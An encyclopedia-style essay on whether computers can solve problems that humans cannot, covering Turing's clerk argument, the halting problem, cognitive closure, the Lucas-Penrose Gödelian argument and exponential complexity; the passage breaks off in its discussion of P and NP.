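# Whether computers can solve problems that humans cannot

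## What it means to say that humans cannot solve a problem

Whether computers can solve problems that humans cannot depends on the limits of human problem solving and on whether machines share them. The question belongs partly to mathematics and computer science, where a theorem can establish exactly what no method will ever do, and partly to the philosophy of knowledge, since people may be unable to check an answer they could not have found. The question is older than the electronic computer, but it became a practical one when programs began to beat the best players of chess and Go. It grew more pressing in October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that they included claimed progress on the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859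 about the distribution of prime numbers.

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "cannot", so both sides can be right. People who think computers solved such problems decades ago usually mean problems that humans would be too slow to solve. People who deny that computers ever could are often thinking that a person with enough time and paper could copy every step the machine took.

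### Lovelace, Turing and a forecast of 1958

In the 1830s the Cambridge mathematician Charles Babbage planned a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, which he never completed. The fullest early account of it began as an article in French by Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, who wrote up the lectures Babbage gave in Turin in 1840. Ada Lovelace translated the article in 1843 and added long notes, in which she warned against exaggerated hopes for the engine. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

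Lovelace made a far less quoted observation a few pages before her remark that a machine would originate nothing. She wrote that some quantities take so much labour to compute that they are practically out of reach, and that a machine might reach them. Her example was the theory of the Moon's motion. Astronomers had published several calculations of about 295 coefficients in the theory, but only 101 matched exactly, and for fourteen they disagreed even on the sign. So Lovelace believed that a machine could deliver answers that people could not reliably get, and she saw no conflict between this and her view that it would originate nothing.

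In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he did his own calculations in a hurry. He also argued that the objection rests on a false assumption, that whoever knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A beginner can know every rule of chess and have no idea who wins from a given position. Working out consequences takes work, and a machine that only obeys orders can still produce something that the person giving the orders did not know. Turing added that the teacher of a machine that learns would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

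This seems a good answer to the claim that machines can tell us nothing new, but a weaker one to the claim that they cannot originate ideas, which is still disputed. Klainerman accepts that many recent machine proofs are correct but denies that they show machines can invent new concepts and theories.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, made the boldest early forecast in an address that Simon gave to a society of operations researchers in November 1957. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also predicted that computers would compose music that critics valued, and that psychological theories would be written as programs. They had some grounds for confidence, because they and J. C. Shaw had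 already written the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the program found a proof more elegant than the one Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had published, and a leading logic journal would not publish a paper that listed the program as co-author.

Computers did not produce the predicted theorem within the ten years, and none beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recall that the address drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. Simon never backed down, and in a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport he called the predictions a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again.

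### Solving, checking and understanding

In passages reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell stress that their program discovered proofs rather than just verifying them, which a simple algorithm could do.

A puzzle of Turing's illustrates the difference between solving a problem, checking an answer and understanding why it is correct. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. *Solving* a problem means producing a correct answer to it. One way is search, which means trying candidates until one passes the test. A searcher who counts up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try. *Checking* that answer takes a few seconds, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. Any procedure, human or mechanical, that accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones is called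 a verifier. Someone who notices that the answer must be a perfect square needs to try only the seven squares in the range, and can then *understand* why 81 is the only solution.

In mathematics, people usually check a proof, which is a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to the statement. A proof can be flawless and still explain little. Klainerman gives the example of Niels Henrik Abel's proof that no formula built from arithmetic and root extraction solves the general equation of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating whether an equation can be solved this way to the symmetries of its roots. Galois's theory transformed algebra, but Klainerman says Abel's original proof has been "essentially forgotten".

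In a result from May 2026, a machine solved a problem and people checked and explained the solution. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) recounts how a general-purpose model built by OpenAI refuted the conjecture after eighty years. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the model's argument and explained it in human mathematical language, although no person had found the argument.

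### Algorithms and machines that learn

An algorithm is a method that leaves nothing to judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method: it consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error; a human being could carry it out with only paper and pencil; and it requires no insight or ingenuity. The third condition mentions a human being because when Turing devised his abstract machine in 1936, a "computer" was a person, and thousands of people earned their living as one.

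Algorithms answer general problems. The question "Is this formula of logic true whatever its parts stand for?" is a general problem when it covers every formula, and a single instance when it concerns one formula. The two are easy to confuse, but a proof that no algorithm settles every instance of a problem does not show that any particular instance is unsolvable, because someone may still settle it by ingenuity or luck.

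For many problems, no algorithm exists or the known ones take far too long, so the solver needs a way to guess where to look. Simon and Newell called this heuristic problem solving. Klainerman describes the same situation in mathematics. Within a fixed logical system, a program can list every possible proof and will eventually reach a proof of any statement that has one, but this is usually too slow to be useful. An AI system helps by proposing promising approaches and trying others when one fails.

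In most current systems those guesses come from a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, loosely inspired by nerve cells. A training procedure gradually adjusts the values until the outputs fit the examples, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Developers train recent models further to reason at length and use tools, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Turing sketched this idea in 1950, using rewards and punishments, and admitted that his own experiment with it was not much of a success. He also saw a weakness in the method, which is that a pupil who hears only "yes" and "no" gets very little information from each lesson.

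### Four senses of "cannot"

Four different claims can hide in the sentence "humans cannot solve this problem".

1. The problem is *closed in principle*: no human could solve it even with unlimited time, paper and patience. This is a very demanding claim, and slowness or boredom is no evidence for it.

2. It is *out of practical reach*: people could solve it by known steps, but not within any human lifetime. The standard test for whether a formula of simple logic is always true lists every combination of true and false for its variables. Ten variables need 1,024 rows, which is a dull day's work. Forty need about 1.1 trillion, and a clerk who completed a row every second without sleeping would need some 35,000 years.

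3. It is *not achieved so far*. This is a claim about history, and it can become false overnight. Erdős's conjecture stood in this position until May 2026. Such a record is evidence of difficulty, though its weight depends on how many able people tried and for how long. A machine's success also spoils the experiment, since nobody can now find out whether a mathematician would have refuted the conjecture unaided in 2030.

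4. People are *unable to understand the answer* even when someone shows it to them. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) describes the choice that arises when a proof is too long to read in a lifetime. Either people accept that a machine has checked it and give up on comprehension, or they ask for a summary that may omit steps the proof needs.

Inability in the fourth sense comes in degrees, and machines are not its only cause. Klainerman's work on the stability of black holes contributed to a proof that runs to well over two thousand pages across many technical papers. He can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter and more conceptual proof.

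### One small case: multiplying two numbers of a hundred digits

The multiplication method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. For two 100-digit numbers, this takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 single-digit multiplications (*Multiplication Reinvented*, CNRS News, 2019), followed by the additions.

Almost nobody could multiply two hundred-digit numbers in their head. Zacharias Dase, a German calculating prodigy who lived from 1824 to 1861, did it in 8 hours 45 minutes, according to Futility Closet's *the best of times* (2005). The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss reckoned that a skilled person with pencil and paper would need about half as long. MacTutor's *Johann Martin Zacharias Dase* reports that Dase also multiplied two eight-digit numbers in 54 seconds. If he worked roughly as schoolchildren do, multiplying each digit of one number by each digit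 of the other, he spent less than a second on each small multiplication with eight digits and more than three seconds with a hundred. Presumably he slowed down because the longer numbers were harder to remember, not because the arithmetic was harder.

Paper removes that burden. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display removes more, because its user can split each number into twenty five-digit blocks and do 400 multiplications instead of 10,000. A computer that performs a billion operations a second does the 10,000 small multiplications in about a hundred-thousandth of a second.

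Humans can in principle multiply two 100-digit numbers. In practice, anyone with paper and a free day can do it, but almost no one can do it from memory. If the two numbers are picked at random, almost certainly no one has ever multiplied that pair, so humans have not solved the problem in the third sense, but this is not evidence about human ability. Anyone who knows why the school method works understands why the answer is right, however long it is. Dase may be an exception. MacTutor records that a mathematician spent six weeks trying to teach him some propositions of Euclid without success, so the fastest human solver of his day had little grasp of mathematics. He was also not perfectly reliable. At one test in 1845 he got every answer wrong, which he blamed on a headache.

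The answer changes again if the problem is reversed and a person must find two factors given only their product. Checking a proposed pair by hand still takes an afternoon, but finding one can be much harder. When Dase proposed in 1849 to compile tables of factors for numbers in the millions, Gauss supported him, but remarked that for much larger numbers the calculation was "entirely impractical".

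### Whether a person with a computer counts as a human

If people who use paper still count as solving a problem, then people who use a computer arguably should too. People have always needed aids to solve hard problems. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) lists the use of external representations among the established accounts of how humans solve problems. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) treats the invention of new formalisms as the usual way mathematicians get round their own cognitive limits. Decimal notation is one such invention, and it makes long multiplication much easier than it is in Roman numerals. On this view the computer is one more aid, and it is nearly always false to say that humans cannot solve a problem, just as it would be false to say that humans cannot see bacteria when they can see them with a microscope.

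A computer differs from paper, though, because it takes steps that no person has taken or will ever look at, whereas paper only stores steps that a person has taken. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that tools extend the limit of what a human can verify but don't remove it, and that the human still has to operate the tool correctly, interpret its output and trust the way it was built. Turing allowed his imaginary human computer a desk calculating machine and said that it was "not important". He was right about what can be solved in principle, but what humans can solve in practice depends on how much the machine contributes.

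Claims about what humans can solve are clearest when they name the aids used. "Humans" or "people" then means people working with paper, books, notation and one another, while "a person with a computer" means anyone who relies on a computer for steps that could not be done by hand in a lifetime. Someone who uses a calculator only to save an afternoon's work still belongs to the first group. By this standard, people with computers proved the four colour theorem in 1976, which people without them had not done.

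The claim that a computer solved a problem needs the same care, because computers do not work unaided either. Language models learn from mathematics that people wrote, and Erdős posed the question about points one unit apart. When a machine "solves" such a problem, it correctly answers a question that someone else thought to ask.

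## Whether any problem is open to machines and closed to people in principle

Some problems may be closed to people in principle, meaning that people couldn't solve them even with unlimited time and paper. According to one argument, based on work Turing published in 1936, computers can't solve such problems either, because a person could copy whatever a computer does. Some philosophers of mind hold that human brains are too limited to reach certain truths that a different kind of mind might reach. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose think instead that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can establish.

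### A clerk with unlimited paper

The simulation argument is short:

1. A computer reaches its answers by carrying out an algorithm.
2. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any algorithm.
3. A person who carries out an algorithm and writes down the correct answer has solved the problem.
4. So no computer can solve a problem that is closed to people in principle.

The best support for the claim about what a person can carry out comes from Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), although he was arguing in the opposite direction, that a simple machine could do anything a human clerk does by following rules. A clerk looks at symbols on squared paper, changes one, and moves to a nearby square. Turing argued that the clerk can use only finitely many symbols, because an infinite stock would include some that differ too little to tell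 apart, and that, for the same reason, only finitely many states of mind matter. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Turing then described a machine with one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind, which would make the same marks in the same order.

A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, reads one square at a time, and works from a finite table of rules. For each internal state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever and needs four states. He also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine whose table is written on its tape. A person can follow these tables too, since each step only involves reading a symbol, finding the matching row and carrying out its instructions. So anyone who can follow the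 universal machine's table can, in principle, run any program.

In principle, a person could also carry out the computations of a machine that learns, though the work would take far longer than a lifetime. A neural network multiplies and adds numbers, which a person can do, and where a program makes a random choice, the person can toss a coin. Training is an algorithm too, so the person could start from the training examples and wouldn't need a finished network.

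The clerk is idealised in several ways, but Turing's paper contains a partial answer to the problem of time. He imagined a clerk who does one step at each sitting and leaves a note explaining how to go on. Anyone could continue from the note, so the calculation could pass from one generation to the next. This stretches the meaning of "a person can", though perhaps not by much, since mathematicians often finish work that others began.

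The assumption that a person has unlimited paper is harder to defend, because a long enough calculation would use up all the matter within reach. But no real computer has unlimited memory either. If both are held to physical limits, the comparison is about speed and storage rather than what is possible in principle.

People also make mistakes. A clerk who made one in every million steps would make about a thousand in a billion-step calculation, and any of them could ruin the answer. Three clerks could instead do each step separately and use the majority answer. If their mistakes were independent, two of them would go wrong on the same step about three times in a trillion, leaving roughly a 0.3% chance of an uncorrected mistake in the whole calculation. More clerks would reduce the risk further. So human error makes the work slower and more tedious, but doesn't seem to put any answer out of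 reach in principle.

One could also deny that every machine works by algorithm. *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf, 2003; originally published in 1967) leaves open whether something that doesn't meet Turing's specifications might still count as a machine. Nobody has built a device that computes something no Turing machine can, so this objection remains hypothetical.

### The Chinese room

The most doubtful step is the inference from carrying out an algorithm to solving the problem. The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known reason for doubt in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man identifies the characters only by their shapes and follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's,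 but he doesn't understand a word of the conversation.

Searle wanted to show that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running the right program. By the same reasoning, a person who carries out a program by hand may not understand the result. Someone who worked through a Go program this way would produce superb moves but might not know the rules of Go. A clerk might write out an encoded proof of a famous conjecture without learning that it was a proof.

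Some of Searle's critics reply that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The dispute matters a great deal for whether machines think, but less here, because the clerk doesn't understand the answer even if the whole system does.

If solving a problem means producing a correct answer, the simulation argument works, and people can in principle produce any answer that a computer can. But the argument does not settle whether they could understand the answer, or even recognise it as one.

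### The Church–Turing thesis and the halting problem

Turing also claimed that his machines can carry out every algorithm. The American logician Alonzo Church had made an equivalent claim slightly earlier, and it is now called the Church–Turing thesis. Nobody can prove it like a theorem, because "algorithm" is an informal notion, and Turing conceded that all arguments for it were "appeals to intuition". But he also had evidence that supported it. His machines could compute π, e and every real number that solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and his definition picked out exactly the same sequences as Church's, although the two definitions looked completely different.

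Turing analysed clerks who follow rules, and a mathematician who has a new idea may be doing something else. The Church-Turing thesis therefore does not settle whether such a mathematician can solve problems that no machine can. It is often misread as a much stronger claim, as when Kurzweil's *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2* presents it as saying that human thought cannot solve any problem that a Turing machine cannot. The simulation argument does not depend on the thesis, since it requires only that people can imitate machines.

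There are also problems that machines can't solve. One is the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. A general method for doing this would settle Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could check these numbers in turn and stop if it found a counterexample, so it would finish only if the conjecture is false.

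No program can do this. Suppose that someone had written a program H that always gave the right verdict. It would then be easy to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P as its input and works as follows:

- D uses H to find out whether P would stop if P had its own text as input.
- If H's verdict is that P would stop, D goes into an endless loop.
- If H's verdict is that P would run for ever, D stops.

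When D is given its own text as input, it runs forever if H outputs that D stops, and it stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so a program like H cannot exist.

The name "halting problem" came later; Turing asked whether a machine would go on printing digits for ever. He chose a longer proof because he thought the quickest one might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". In his proof, a machine goes through the descriptions of all machines, tests each one, and copies a digit from the output of each that passes. When it reaches its own description, the digit it has to copy is the one it is computing, so it can never finish that step.

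Turing used this to answer a famous question from the German mathematician David Hilbert, whether a mechanical method could decide if any given formula of basic logic is provable. For each machine, Turing constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. A method for deciding provability would therefore also decide whether a machine ever prints a 0, which he had already shown no machine can do.

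Other unsolvable problems do not appear to be about programs. The computer scientist Jie Wang, in Fortune (2023), gives the example of covering an entire grid with dominoes from a given set so that touching ends match. No algorithm can determine, for every set, whether this is possible.

All of these results concern general methods, and someone may still prove that a particular program never stops. Turing considered an infinite list recording which machines keep printing. He thought it possible that people could work out as many entries as they liked, but not by any uniform process. After a certain number of entries, they would need an "essentially new method" to continue. If people can always find the new method and machines cannot, then people can in principle solve problems that are closed to machines, which is roughly what Lucas came to believe.

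Quantum computers change how fast some problems can be solved, but not which problems are computable. One such problem is factoring, and Wang's example is 688,826,081, which equals 25,253 × 27,277. In the mid-1990s the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method of factoring whose number of steps grows only moderately with the length of the number. Mathematicians believe that ordinary computers have no comparable method, but an ordinary computer can eventually factor any number by trying every possible divisor. It can also imitate a quantum computer by keeping track of the quantities that determine the probability of each outcome. This can take an enormous amount of memory, since 300 quantum bits can require 2³⁰⁰ quantities, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the imitation is an algorithm, so a clerk with unlimited paper could carry it out. Quantum computers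 also cannot decide the halting problem, because an ordinary program could then decide it by imitating them, and no ordinary program can.

### Cognitive closure

A clerk can produce any answer that a computer can, but people may be unable to understand some of the answers. The American linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people might solve one day, from mysteries, which human minds are not equipped to solve. He pointed out that a rat can learn many mazes but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the term "epistemic boundedness" for limits of this kind. Both thought that a mind needs a good deal of inborn structure to learn anything, and that this structure probably puts some ideas out of its reach.

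The British philosopher Colin McGinn turned this general suspicion into an argument about consciousness. *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to an understanding of that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn argues that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces consciousness, because otherwise consciousness would be a miracle. People could look for this property by examining their own experience or by studying the brain. But introspection doesn't reveal how experiences depend on the brain. Observing the brain reveals only physical things in space, and the theories people invent to explain those observations add only more physical things. McGinn sees no other route, so he concludes that people will never find the property.

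McGinn also argues that a complete theory of how brains produce experience would cover bats, and that anyone who understood it would know what a bat's experiences are like. He thinks people can't know this, and concludes that they can't understand the theory.

Nearly every step of this argument has critics. Philosophers who think that consciousness is an illusion, or that it doesn't depend on the brain in any natural way, deny that the missing property exists. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the way McGinn dismissed brain science. In a 1991 review, quoted in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017), he complained that someone who claims to know the outer limits of human understanding should at least look at the new concepts scientists have developed. He also found the comparison with monkeys unconvincing, because a monkey can't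 even understand the question of what an electron is, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to be puzzled by it.

McGinn had tried to block this reply by imagining a mind that works the way the Scottish philosopher David Hume thought human minds do, with all its ideas copied from things it has perceived. Such a mind might notice that the physical world needs explaining, but it could never explain it because it could never form the idea of an atom. This seems coherent, and it shows that a mind may be able to ask a question it can't answer, but not that people are in this position. McGinn's own historical example somewhat weakens his case. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought that humans could never reach the true science of matter, and McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong.

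The physicist David Deutsch rejects cognitive closure. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. Part of his argument rests on the universality of computers. A human brain can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory, and people can add to both by writing things down and building machines. If understanding is a kind of computation, then the only obstacles are speed and memory, and people can overcome them. Deutsch also thinks that declaring part of the world forever inexplicable to humans is no better than believing in the supernatural.

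The argument from computation faces the Chinese room objection again. If a person simulated by hand the brain of an alien physicist who understood consciousness, the right computation would take place, but the person might learn nothing from it. Deutsch has to show that people can understand any new idea and think with it themselves, and the universality of computers doesn't establish this. The record of science is better evidence, because people have so far learned calculus, relativity and quantum theory with brains that evolved for other purposes.

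Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry accept that there may be limits to what people can grasp, but deny that these limits would keep people from having a true theory. They distinguish representing the world correctly from intuitively understanding it, and argue that either can occur without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, is easy to grasp but false. According to quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once, which perhaps nobody can picture, yet physicists use the theory to make accurate predictions. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence is bafflement, a sense that consciousness is eerie and that no explanation would satisfy. This bafflement is evidence that people might not intuitively grasp the true theory, but McGinn concluded that they could never reach it.

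This seems right as a criticism of McGinn, though Vlerick and Boudry add that they haven't shown that every problem is open to people. They also note that intuition can change, since the idea that the Earth moves once seemed as absurd as anything in quantum mechanics does now. But physicists who find quantum mechanics baffling still know how to apply it, extend it and connect it with other things they know. A person who had a list of true sentences about consciousness but could do nothing with them would be much worse off. Using a theory takes more than possessing it, though less than grasping it intuitively, and a theory that people could print but never use would be a serious case of closure.

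McGinn wrote about human beings, and his argument does not by itself show that a machine could do better. The machine would need concepts that people can't acquire. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models already have some. They mean distinctions that affect what a model does but that people couldn't adequately express at all. A distinction that a language merely lacks a word for would not count. Russian speakers, for example, have to choose between one word for lighter blue and another for darker blue, but English speakers can see the difference too.

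Pierucci and colleagues argue partly from mathematics. Finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, but an infinite set of internal states has too many possible properties for any such list, so most of those properties have no description. This doesn't seem to help much with actual models, because a trained model is a finite file of numbers, and that file, together with the program that runs it, completely describes what the model computes. Pierucci and colleagues themselves treat it as an open empirical question whether models use any distinctions beyond human concepts. They suggest that researchers might locate such a distinction inside a model, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to say what it means. If that happened, people would have an exact description of something they didn't understand, which is very close to the situation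 Vlerick and Boudry describe.

### Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose base their case for human superiority on a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of a language, axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, all exact enough for a machine to check whether something is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic fails to prove some true arithmetical statement.

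Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, which turned questions about proofs into questions about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, G, which is true exactly when no number is the number of a proof of G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which amounts to the negation of G, and so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, so G is true. The system can reproduce this reasoning, so it can prove that if it is consistent, then G is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

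Penrose prefers a version about programs, which Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (1995), traces back to Turing's work. Suppose A is a sound test for programs that run for ever, meaning that A stops on a program and input only if that program runs for ever on that input. All programs that take one number as input can be put in a numbered list. Using A to test program *n* on the input *n* is itself a computation that starts from one number, so it is in the list, say as program *k*. When A tests program *k* on the input *k*, it is therefore doing the same computation as program *k* on that input. If A stopped, program *k* would stop too, and A would be unsound. So neither stops. Anyone who knows that A is sound can therefore conclude that program *k* runs for ever on the input *k*, which A can never establish.

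### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas put his argument forward in 1961. It has these steps:

1. Every machine that proves theorems corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot prove.
3. A human being can see that G is true.
4. So a human being can do something that the machine cannot. The same reasoning applies to every machine, and therefore the mind is not a machine.

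One can easily build a second machine that has the first machine's G as an extra axiom. Lucas knew this, and pointed out that the second machine has an unprovable sentence of its own. He thought the mind could outdo each machine in turn.

Most critics deny that a human being can see that G is true. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued this in *Minds and Machines* (1960), in response to an earlier version of the argument. People can prove that if the machine is consistent, then G is true, but the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, people would have to know that the machine is consistent, and Putnam saw no reason to think they could find this out for a complicated machine. Being confident that a system is consistent is not enough, because the confidence may be mistaken. The German logician Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms that he thought were secure, and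 in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that the argument fails if human minds are inconsistent, or if nobody can establish that they are consistent. An inconsistent formal system can prove every sentence, including G, so Gödel's theorem does not limit a machine that copies human mathematicians along with their contradictions.

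Benacerraf found an equivocation in Lucas's argument. Gödel showed that the machine cannot prove G from its own axioms by its own rules. Lucas can't do that either, but he can argue informally that G is true, and Gödel's theorem doesn't obviously prevent a machine from doing something similar. Benacerraf compared this with other supposed consequences of the theorem, which always need a philosophical assumption as well. He concluded that the theorem could show at most that if a person is a machine, that person can't find out which machine.

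In *Satan stultified*, Lucas (1968) replied that he had offered a method for refuting anyone who claims that the mind is a particular machine, not a direct proof that minds are more than machines. His opponent must first specify the machine. This makes his position easier to defend but much less interesting, because the method can't refute a critic who holds that some machine matches the human mind but admits to having no idea which one.

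Penrose revived the argument in two books and stated his conclusion more cautiously. He claimed that mathematicians do not discover truths using any algorithm they could know to be sound. In his review of the later book, *Shadows of the mind* (1995), Putnam objected that this overlooks the obvious possibility that a program matching human mathematicians might be too long and complicated for anyone to understand well enough to see that it was sound. Mathematicians could already be running such a program without being able to verify its soundness.

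The logician Solomon Feferman is an especially useful critic because he agreed with Penrose that the mind is very unlikely to be a computer. He found many technical mistakes in the book, such as blurring the distinction between consistency and a stronger condition, and crediting another logician with a result of Gödel's. Feferman thought Penrose could fix these mistakes without changing his main argument, but that the argument would still fail to support its conclusion.

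Penrose had suggested that people know a system is sound because they understand the mathematical objects it describes and can see that its axioms are true of them. Feferman replied that people can become confident that a system is consistent in other ways. Logicians can sometimes prove that if a weaker and more trustworthy system is consistent, a stronger one must be as well. He thought all the mathematics that scientists need can probably be reduced in this way to the standard axioms for whole numbers. This undermines Penrose's appeal to a special kind of insight, since such a reduction is ordinary mathematics, which a machine could check and perhaps find. Feferman also thought it far from clear that the axioms of set theory describe a definite collection of objects, and Gödel had doubts about this in the 1930s.

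Feferman thought that mathematicians rely on an understanding that machines cannot share. His reason was that nobody finds a proof by listing every possible proof until the right one turns up. But this describes how people search for proofs, whereas Gödel's theorem concerns what a system can prove however long it searches. The theorem would apply to a machine that searched with good guesses as well as to one that searched blindly.

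Penrose has another argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers much more interesting and novel. Suppose mathematicians assume that their abilities amount to a certain system F. They believe their own reasoning is sound, so they conclude that F is sound, and that it remains sound when they add the assumption that they are F. They can then see that the enlarged system's own sentence G is true, yet that system, which is supposed to capture the reasoning they used, cannot prove G. Penrose infers that they are not F. Chalmers blames the belief that mathematicians can know their own reasoning to be sound, which he thinks leads to contradiction whether or not they are machines. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, similarly finds that the argument seems to depend on a notion of truth without the usual restrictions, which is inconsistent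 by itself.

Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. The American logician George Boolos doubted even this, remarking in a passage Feferman quotes that it isn't obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine.

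Suppose Gödel was right and some equation has no solutions, although no human could prove it. A machine with an extra axiom might prove it in one line. People could check that line, or write it themselves, but they would have no reason to believe the axiom. A machine that just printed "no solutions" would also be correct, as would a person who guessed. People could therefore have the right answer without a good reason to believe it.

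## Problems with too many steps for a person

A clerk with unlimited paper and time could carry out any computation that a computer can, but people work slowly and live for a few decades, so some problems take too many steps for a person to finish. Computers have solved several famous problems of this kind, usually after mathematicians had reduced infinitely many cases to a finite list.

### How fast people think

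People can keep very little in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items, plus or minus two. *Artificial Stupidity* still gives this figure for working memory, the short-term store people think with. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued that working memory holds only about four items, and that people had reached seven by grouping items or silently repeating them. Miller also discussed how well people can identify a single stimulus, such as a tone, from a known set. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* puts the average result of such experiments at about 2.5 bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 2.5 bits are enough to tell about six tones apart.

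Paper makes up for a small memory, but it doesn't make people much faster. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about ten bits of information a second. An expert typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so typing carries about ten bits a second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, or about 12 bits a second. Across the activities they compare, the rates run from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

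These figures leave out most of what the brain does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that they count only what changes the outcome of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. The light receptors in one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits a second, and the brain turns this into a recognisable scene without apparent effort. But people can't redirect their visual system to check logical formulas, so the low figures are the ones that matter for long calculations.

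A clerk who did one step a second without ever sleeping would need about 32 billion years to finish a calculation of 10¹⁸ steps, more than twice the age of the universe. A computer that does a billion steps a second would need about 32 years, and the fastest supercomputers need about a second. Eight billion people who shared the work perfectly could finish in about four years, but nobody has organised anything like this. Many calculations also can't be divided so neatly, because each step depends on the one before.

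### Exponential growth, P and NP

Speed helps much less when the number of steps grows exponentially. If a problem consists of yes-or-no choices and the only method is to try every combination, each extra choice doubles the work:

| Choices | Combinations | Person, one a second | Computer, a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 34 years | 1 second |
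| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 billion years | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years | 40 trillion years |

The computer in the table is a billion times faster than the person, but it can handle only about thirty more choices in the same time. Making it another billion times faster would add about thirty more. No machine could solve a problem with a few hundred choices by trying every combination.

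Computer scientists therefore ask how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check within a similar limit. One example in NP is whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every map, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each border once.

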